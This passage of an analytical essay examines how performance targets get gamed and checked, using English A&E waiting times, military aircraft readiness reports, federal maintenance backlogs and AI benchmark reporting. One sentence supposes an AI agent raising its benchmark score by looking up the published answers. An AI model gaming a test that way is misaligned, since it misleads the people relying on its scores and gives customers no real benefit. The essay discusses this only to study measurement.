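England last met the 95 percent target for a full year in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that performance fell to 70.8 percent in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9 percent in 2025–26. Major departments, which treat the most serious cases, reached 60.9 percent, while centres for minor injuries reached about 97 percent.

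Part of the recovery came from visits to minor injury centres growing faster than visits to major departments. If the mix of visits had stayed as it was in 2022–23, performance in 2025–26 would have been about 73.9 percent, so the change accounts for roughly one of the four percentage points gained. It may benefit people with minor injuries, but it doesn't mean that major departments are treating people faster.

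In September 2026, NHS England announced in *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) that A&E departments had seen record numbers of patients within four hours. This number can rise even when performance gets worse, because more people now visit A&E. About 20.8 million visits ended within four hours in 2013–14 and about 21 million in 2025–26, but the number that took longer rose from about 0.9 million to 7 million. In *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, Lister (2026) made a similar complaint about the organisation's claims in November, calling the improvement very small.

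Since 2023 NHS England has also set lower interim targets, most of which apply only to March. In March 2026 the target was 78 percent and hospitals reached 77.1 percent. In January they had reached 72.5 percent, according to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026). Performance is usually worse in winter, so the difference doesn't prove that hospitals made a special effort for March. But in 2024, when the interim target also applied to March, Galloway accused hospitals of gaming that month's figures and leaving the sickest patients at risk, in the opinion column *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*.

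The target for 2028–29 is an average of 85 percent over the year, which will be harder to reach with a temporary surge. NHS England also plans stronger financial incentives. Tying payments to the annual average would give hospitals less reason to concentrate on one month, but they could still raise the figure by treating minor cases first.

Once a patient has been in A&E for more than four hours, the target gives the hospital no further reason to hurry. The share of patients staying at least 12 hours in larger and specialist departments rose from about 3 percent before the pandemic to about 10 percent in 2025–26. In 2025 NHS England set a limit of 10 percent for these stays, about three times the pre-pandemic share, and hospitals met it. The National Audit Office estimates that more than 500,000 stays in 2025 lasted over 24 hours, but nobody has validated the data.

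A separate monthly count measures waits only from the time a doctor decides to admit the patient. By this measure, 71,517 people waited more than 12 hours in January 2026, the most since records began in 2010. The count still misses many long stays. If someone arrives at 8 a.m., a doctor decides to admit them at 4 p.m. and they get a bed at 3 a.m., they have spent 19 hours in the department but are left out of the count because only the last 11 hours are measured.

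Figures from the Office for National Statistics suggest that people who stay 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who stay two hours. Some of this difference probably reflects how ill patients were on arrival. But a hospital that tried to improve its four-hour figure by leaving the longest-staying patients until last could do much more harm than the hospitals that made last-minute admissions in 2011.

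### Where the English result may not apply

The target worked partly because waiting time itself mattered to patients. A shorter wait can help someone with a heart attack even if the hospital shortens it only to avoid a fine. When an AI agent raises its benchmark score by looking up the published answers, a customer with a new bug gets no comparable benefit.

A&E doctors also had reasons beyond the target to look after their patients. They would treat someone with a knife wound immediately regardless of the waiting-time target, which limited how far hospitals could sacrifice urgent cases to improve the figure. A contractor paid to meet a spare-parts target may have less reason to care whether the aircraft can fly.

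The result may not even hold in the same hospitals today. Average bed occupancy has risen from 87 to 92 percent, and in May 2026 an average of 2,241 patients were waiting in A&E corridors in each 24-hour period. A placeholder admission takes up some money and a nurse's time when the ward has a spare bed, but if there are no others free, the patient who goes home untreated the next morning may have kept someone with pneumonia in a corridor overnight.

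## Reporting and checking that reveal the difference

Researchers could tell that England's four-hour target had helped patients because they had death records as well as waiting-time figures. Most readers of a performance report have no such additional records, but the organisation that writes the report often already holds the missing information in its repair logs, rosters and bills.

### A squadron at 80 percent

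Suppose a fighter squadron reports that 16 of its 20 aircraft are ready, which meets its target of 80 percent. It actually owns 28 aircraft, but it doesn't count five that are at a depot and three that have lost too many parts to fly soon. A fuller report might look like this:

| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ready on the reporting day | 15 | 16 |
| Aircraft counted | 25 | 20 |
| Headline rate | 60 percent | 80 percent |
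| Aircraft owned | 28 | 28 |
| Share of owned aircraft ready | 54 percent | 57 percent |
| Average share of owned aircraft ready over the quarter | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Overdue maintenance | 600 hours | 900 hours |
| Time spent swapping parts | 60 hours | 180 hours |
| Mechanics' time borrowed from other squadrons | 0 hours | 120 hours |

The headline rate rose by 20 percentage points, mostly because the squadron now counts fewer aircraft. It had one more aircraft ready on the reporting day than a year earlier, but no more on average over the quarter. Its overdue maintenance grew by 300 hours, and other squadrons lost 120 hours of their mechanics' time.

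A commander who needs aircraft tomorrow can still use the figure of 16, but someone deciding whether other squadrons should copy this one needs the rest of the table, including last year's figures calculated the same way. For the same reason, a depot that revises a due date should keep reporting the original date.

A maintenance backlog can grow because inspectors find old problems as well as because mechanics defer work. Suppose a squadron's backlog grew by 300 hours in a year. If 450 hours of maintenance fell due and the mechanics did 400, deferred work would account for only 50 hours of the increase. The other 250 could be repairs for corrosion that had been there for years until a more thorough inspector found it. As with depot delays, punishing the squadron for the whole increase would discourage thorough inspections.

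Displaced work is the hardest item to fill in because someone else has the records. Defense One's *The Wrong Way to Gauge Readiness*, an opinion piece defending the Pentagon, claims that the 2018 order to get certain fighter fleets to 80 percent took limited resources from other equipment and hurt its readiness, but gives no figures. To test the claim, an auditor would need to know how many spare parts the other fleets received that year and what happened to their readiness.

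### What a solved task costs

Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 programming tasks at $4 per attempt. For each task, a developer also spends 15 minutes explaining what is needed and checking the result, which costs $15 at $60 an hour. The developer accepts only 56 of the 70 solutions.

| What the buyer counts | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | $400 ÷ 100 | $4.00 |
| Each solved task | $400 ÷ 70 | $5.71 |
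| Each solved task, including the developer's time | $1,900 ÷ 70 | $27.14 |
| Each accepted solution, including the developer's time | $1,900 ÷ 56 | $33.93 |

The last figure is also the point at which the agent starts to save money. Say a developer working alone would charge h dollars per task. Without the agent, the 100 tasks cost 100h. With it, the company pays $1,900 and the developer still has to do the 44 tasks without an accepted solution, for a total of 1,900 + 44h. The two are equal when

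56h = 1,900, so h = $33.93

If a developer costs $60 an hour, the agent is worth using for tasks that would take the developer more than about 34 minutes. A buyer who knew only the $5.71 figure might use it for six-minute tasks and lose money on every one.

The full calculation also shows that halving the developer's time per task would save more than halving the agent's price, lowering the cost of each accepted solution to $20.54 rather than $30.36.

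Even $33.93 leaves out the cost of maintaining the code, which paired tests of later tasks could help estimate. The report should also include the number of attempts the agent had, the harness it used and its time limit. Any claim that the agent has improved should be accompanied by the earlier version's result under the same conditions.

### Counting swaps without the hours

A law passed for fiscal 2001 required the Pentagon to tell Congress about cannibalization in its quarterly readiness reports. The Pentagon first did so in the report for the quarter ending 30 June 2001. GAO recommended that it also report how many hours mechanics spent on cannibalization, but the first report left the hours out and the Pentagon didn't agree to add them later.

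A report that counts swaps but not the hours spent on them can give the wrong impression of whether cannibalization is improving. If mechanics made 100 one-hour swaps last quarter and 50 six-hour swaps this quarter, Congress would see the count fall by half, although the hours had tripled.

GAO also recommended that the services collect reliable data on the practice and draw up strategies to reduce it. The Pentagon agreed with the intent of collecting better data and said it had begun its own study. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented. Adding the hours alone wouldn't have been enough, since the Navy may have failed to report up to half of its swaps.

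### Postponed maintenance in the accounts

US federal agencies also have to estimate how much maintenance they have postponed. The main rule is *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 42* (2012), issued by FASAB, the board that sets federal accounting standards. It covers maintenance that an agency didn't do when it should have or had planned to, including funded work that was delayed.

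Agencies must report the backlog at the start and end of each year and explain any significant change. They must also describe how they decide which repairs come first, and say which property they leave out of the estimate and why. A squadron that followed these rules would have to report both the 600 hours and the 900 hours and explain the difference.

However, each agency decides what condition is acceptable. Suppose an agency has 100 buildings and a new roof costs $50,000. If it wants every roof to last at least five more years, it may need to replace 45, so its backlog is $2.25 million. If it only wants roofs that don't leak today, it may need to replace 20, so its backlog is $1 million. The agency could therefore cut its backlog by more than half by switching to the lower standard, without repairing any roofs. The rule does require it to explain such a change and its effect on the estimate.

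Agencies can also make the estimate either by inspecting their property and pricing the repairs, or by comparing what they spent on maintenance with a forecast of what it should have cost. The National Academies reported concerns that an earlier version of the rule might require agencies to inspect all of their buildings, and that the forecasting method required data that didn't reflect how people manage buildings. The 2012 rule lets agencies spread inspections over several years, which saves money but means some of the estimates will be out of date.

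The rule also removed the options to give low and high estimates and to separate critical repairs from others. A reader may therefore see a single large number without knowing how uncertain it is or how much of it is urgent. FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 40* called postponed maintenance a cost but said it was "not sufficiently measurable" for the basic financial statements, so agencies report it as supplementary information.

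Auditors have long found problems with repair backlog estimates. In 2008 GAO found that neither the Pentagon nor the agency that manages federal offices tracked a backlog. The Pentagon rated each building by comparing its repair costs with its value, while the other agency calculated the cost of repairs needed over the next ten years. GAO warned that backlog estimates could be too low if they relied on standard industry costs, or too high if they included buildings that agencies might demolish. The Navy's 2021 financial report listed only about a tenth of its ship maintenance backlog, which suggests that the 2012 rule didn't solve the problem.

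Even a consistent estimate of a repair backlog can be hard to interpret, because rising prices increase it as well as undone work. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2023) found that the backlog at four civilian agencies grew by about $22 billion, or 83 percent, from fiscal 2017 to 2022. Officials blamed tight budgets, rising labour and material costs, and the size and age of their property. If prices had risen by 30 percent, for example, the same repairs would have cost 30 percent more, and the amount of undone work would have grown by only about 41 percent. Also reporting the backlog at constant prices would separate price increases from growth in undone work.

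The Pentagon now reports a backlog for its buildings and runways, which by fiscal 2025 was more than double the $137 billion of fiscal 2020. In GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026), officials argued that they already inform Congress of the risk by publishing this figure. GAO disagreed because the Pentagon hadn't worked out how the backlog affected its missions or the people living on its bases. Worn carpets would matter less than failing runways, even if the repairs cost the same.

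### What papers on AI benchmarks leave out

AI benchmarks have no equivalent accounting rule. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began as an attempt to understand why two reports gave scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on the same benchmark. The reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon's reading the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

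They then examined the papers that introduced 12 well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones in which models answer questions or write short programs. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how fully it described the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers 0.66. The average for the older papers leaves out the harness score because those benchmarks didn't use harnesses.

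None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models. None identified the exact software environment either, so someone repeating a test might unknowingly use a different version. The papers did better on other details, and the researchers found omissions but no false statements.

The gap between the two groups is probably real, but its size depends on debatable scoring. For example, one of the older papers got full marks for cost because it reported the computing used to train its models. An agent paper that also reported training costs got zero because it omitted running costs. Giving the older paper a zero as well would lower its group's average to about 0.59.

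Leaving out the question about harnesses would slightly lower the agent papers' average, to 0.36, so the scores don't support the researchers' suggestion that this question pulled the average down. A single auditor scored every paper once, and scored two of the agent papers only from their summaries and online documentation. The study covers papers that introduced benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how much AI companies disclose when they announce new models.

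Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that after each run, the harness automatically save a file listing the software versions, settings, costs and types of failure. A leaderboard could require this file with every score. Producing the file would take researchers little time once someone had set up the process, though a complete file wouldn't show that the test was good.

### When reports ask for the impossible

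Asking people for more information can also make their reports less honest. For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) talked with scores of US Army officers about the growing number of tasks that headquarters required them to complete and certify. A 2002 study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. They could complete at most 86 percent of it, but officers rarely felt able to report less than 100 percent.

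Officers therefore chose which tasks to do and which to only report as done. One captain said that a nine-person squad would have its smartest member take an online course nine times to get everyone a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if he had to move them the next day.

These were false reports rather than workarounds, but they had a similar cause. The extra paperwork could reduce what headquarters learned. In Afghanistan and Iraq, units had to prepare a slide presentation after every contact with the enemy, and one senior officer said people stopped reporting contacts to avoid the work.

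Many of the people who received these reports knew they were unreliable. "Nobody believes the data," said one officer on the Army staff. Adding another form would have taken more of the commanders' time without giving the staff a figure they trusted.

Wong and Gerras recommend cutting the number of requirements, accepting honest reports of 85 percent compliance, and checking minor tasks by sampling or auditing instead of asking for an officer's signature. Sampling can take very little work. Suppose 40 of the 100 soldiers with certificates for a course never took it. If an inspector picks ten of the 100 at random and asks them about the course, the chance that all ten took it is less than 1 percent.

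The discussions don't show how common false reporting was, because Wong and Gerras didn't survey a representative sample of officers. It probably wasn't new, since they quote a 1970 Army study that called inaccurate reporting "rampant".

Reports can also be wrong because people don't understand the rules. The DoD Inspector General's *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018) examined squadrons flying F/A-18 fighters and CH-53E helicopters. According to Defense Daily, nine of the ten squadron commanders reported readiness incorrectly. Five gave the wrong number of mission capable aircraft, generally one to three too many. In a squadron of 12, three extra aircraft would raise the mission capable rate by 25 percentage points.

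The auditors blamed a lack of oversight and unclear guidance, which commanders interpreted in different ways. A clearer definition would prevent some of these errors without more paperwork. It wouldn't help with the captain's vehicles, because he already knew his figure was misleading.

### Testing without warning

Todd Harrison, a defence analyst, proposed testing military units at random with very little notice and limiting what they could borrow from other units. CSBA's *Measure Troops’ Readiness by Results, Random Tests, Report Says* explains his concern that units temporarily improve their readiness before planned exercises through extra training and borrowed equipment. English hospitals made similar temporary improvements when they knew which week the government would measure.

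Harrison also wanted the military to measure what units could do, such as how close a squadron's bombs landed to their targets during an inspection, instead of how much they spent or trained. He cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, that found no link between pilots' total flying hours and their performance in air combat drills. Practice within the previous ten days helped, but practice more than 30 days earlier appeared to have no effect. If so, a squadron that knows the date of a test could do well by practising the week before, but lose much of that advantage within a month.

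Random testing can reveal a widespread problem even if most units aren't tested. Suppose a service has 40 squadrons and tests four each quarter, choosing them afresh each time. A squadron has about a 66 percent chance of avoiding a test all year. But if ten of the 40 can't do what they report, the chance that all 16 tests miss them is less than 1 percent. Every commander also has to prepare, because any squadron could be chosen next.

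A bad result doesn't always mean that a squadron is unready for war. Harrison himself said the military might not need to keep pilots at their best all the time. A test with two hours' notice is too strict for a squadron that would have two weeks' warning before a real deployment, so the inspector should give each unit roughly as much notice as it would really get. Tests also use fuel and flying hours, and they interrupt training that a squadron may need more than another test.

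For AI benchmarks, the closest equivalent is testing models on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. Some benchmarks keep adding new tasks so that models are less likely to have learned the answers in advance, but the new tasks can still be unfair or have faulty tests.

### Inspecting the work as well as the records

Once a squadron has to report its overdue maintenance hours, it has a reason to make that number look better too. It could mark unfinished jobs as complete, lower the estimated time for each repair or decide that some inspections are unnecessary. Reporting overdue hours is still useful because the squadron has to distort two figures instead of one, but an auditor may also need to inspect the aircraft.

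GAO found this problem with building repairs on military bases. According to the services' records, they completed between 68 and 89 percent of emergency repairs within a day. But 17 of the 37 organisations GAO interviewed said maintenance offices sometimes closed a job before finishing it. Army technicians didn't have to correct inaccurate start and end dates, and about 2.4 million jobs in the Air Force's records had missing dates. GAO concluded that it couldn't use the figures to judge whether repairs were on time.

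Other problems never reached the records. Army auditors inspected barracks at three bases and found about 300 unreported problems affecting life, health or safety, which even a perfect audit of the repair records would have missed. Similarly, surveys of English patients found much longer waits than hospitals had recorded.

These inspections need staff and money. The Pentagon division that oversees maintenance rules for the department's buildings has only two government employees, with occasional help from contractors. Officials at a Marine Corps base in Hawaii told GAO that they couldn't afford to do all the quality checks the service required. If officials responded by signing for checks they hadn't done, the rule would make the records less accurate.

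Sampling takes less time than inspecting every aircraft, but the estimate is less certain. Suppose the squadron with 28 aircraft has 900 hours of overdue work, or about 32 hours per aircraft, with a standard deviation of 15 hours. A full inspection takes ten hours per aircraft, so inspecting them all would take 280 hours, nearly as much as the 300-hour growth in the backlog.

| Aircraft inspected | Inspection time | Approximate margin of error for the backlog |
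|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 hours | ±470 hours |
| 14 | 140 hours | ±170 hours |
| 28 | 280 hours | None from sampling |

Inspecting five aircraft wouldn't show whether the backlog had grown from 600 to 900 hours, but inspecting 14 probably would. Even then, two mechanics might disagree about how long a repair will take. A small sample may still show whether people are closing jobs early, since even one job marked complete on an aircraft that still has the fault is worth investigating.

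### Too many results at the target

An auditor can also look for suspicious patterns using the reports alone. Suppose several squadrons each have 20 aircraft and a target of 80 percent, or 16 ready aircraft. Forty of their monthly reports show either 15 or 16 ready, and 31 of those show 16. If both numbers were equally likely and the reports were independent, the chance of seeing 16 at least that often would be about one in 3,000.

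Such clustering can have an innocent cause. Mechanics may work late to repair the sixteenth aircraft because they know they need it to meet the target. The repair is real, though it may have delayed a more important one. Auditors can use the pattern to choose which reports to check against flight and repair records.

Researchers used a cluster like this to estimate how the English four-hour target affected patients, but a monthly readiness figure usually contains too little information for a similar estimate.

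A squadron that expects this check can avoid the obvious cluster by reporting 17 ready aircraft instead of 16. Reporting 17 every month might also look odd, but proving the figure false would require an inspection.

### Checking again after the deadline

Some costs become visible only after the reporting period ends. Most of the English hospitals' improvement in 2003 disappeared the week after the government measured it. Measuring again later can show whether performance lasts and whether people catch up on postponed work, although the improvement may also fade for other reasons, such as a flu outbreak.

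Holding back some of a contractor's payment until the follow-up would give it less reason to arrange a temporary improvement. Suppose a contractor gets a bonus B for reaching a target, and reaching it briefly costs c. If the client holds back a fraction h and pays it only if the improvement lasts, a temporary improvement is profitable when

(1 − h)B > c

If the client pays the $1 million bonus immediately, the contractor gains $700,000 from a temporary improvement that costs $300,000. If the client holds back half the bonus, the contractor still gains $200,000. The client would have to hold back more than 70 percent to remove the incentive.

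This calculation assumes that the contractor can't arrange another temporary improvement just before the second check. To make that harder, the client could use the average over the following six months or check on random days. The client should also look at the maintenance backlog, since a contractor might keep the rate high for six months by postponing even more work.

Holding back payment also hurts honest contractors. A contractor that made a lasting repair would have to wait for its money and might lose it because of a storm or parts shortage it couldn't control, so it would probably charge more to cover that risk. Not penalizing contractors for such events would be fairer, but could lead to the same arguments over responsibility that surrounded the F-35 fees.

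### Keeping a benchmark in repair

Benchmarks can develop a backlog of faults too. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. Its creators reviewed version 2.0 carefully before release, but within months people had filed more than 50 reports of possible faults.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, call the accumulated faults "benchmark maintenance debt". They found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, and the maintainers repaired them in version 2.1. More than half of the faulty tasks had tests that didn't match their instructions. In one, the agent had to make a database query faster, but the test also required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention.

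Twelve tasks had problems because something they depended on, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the release. Another common problem was that the benchmark gave agents too little time, memory or disk space, so an agent could fail even if its approach was correct. In these cases the headline score understated agents' capabilities.

To find faults, the researchers had one AI agent collect evidence about each task, a second diagnose the problem and suggest a repair, and a third challenge the diagnosis and run a known correct solution. Human maintainers then decided what to change. The agents couldn't change the benchmark themselves.

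Human review was important because the system missed some faulty tasks and wrongly flagged others. It found about 71 percent of the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and about 57 percent of the tasks it flagged were among those 28. That is equivalent to flagging 35 tasks, 20 of them correctly. These figures may overstate how well the system finds faults by itself, because it had also helped choose which tasks needed repairs. In a separate trial on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, people confirmed 12 of its 14 warnings but found several faults it had missed.

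The researchers tested 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. The rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958, although some combinations moved by up to three places and some scores changed by as much as 12 percentage points. On the overall trend, an agent that had scored 50 percent gained about four points. The two weakest agents did slightly worse, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and a working test doesn't help an agent that can't solve the task. Some repairs also made tests stricter.

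A repaired benchmark can still mislead readers who don't know its time limit. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with a basic one called Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap almost disappeared. Codex mainly helped the model work faster, which is useful to customers who need quick results but doesn't mean the model could solve many more tasks.

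Repairs also make it harder to compare scores over time. If one company reports 70 percent on version 2.0 and another reports 74 percent on version 2.1, the difference may come entirely from the repairs. Maintainers can number each version and publish every change, as the researchers recommend, but someone still has to pay to retest older agents, and to retest them again as more software packages and websites change.

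### When readiness figures are secret

Outsiders can't run most of these checks on military units because the figures are classified. In *Ready or Not* (Hull, 2026), a former Marine Corps readiness official uses invented data to illustrate his points and acknowledges that secrecy can make the subject harder to study.

Secrecy can also hide bad reporting for years. An Inspector General's audit in October 2013 found that six V-22 Osprey squadrons had recorded their aircraft's condition incorrectly or incompletely most of the time. The public learned of the audit only in August 2015, after the newspaper Marine Corps Times filed a freedom of information request. According to the newspaper's *Osprey readiness a challenge years after troubling report* (2015), the recorded readiness rates for fiscal 2009 to 2011 were between 45 and 58 percent; the goal was 82 percent.

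Inspectors with security clearance can still check secret figures and publish how accurate they are. In 2018 the Inspector General told the public how many Marine squadrons had misreported their readiness and by roughly how many aircraft. Publishing a similar result every year for a random sample of squadrons would show whether reporting was improving without revealing which squadrons were ready to fight.
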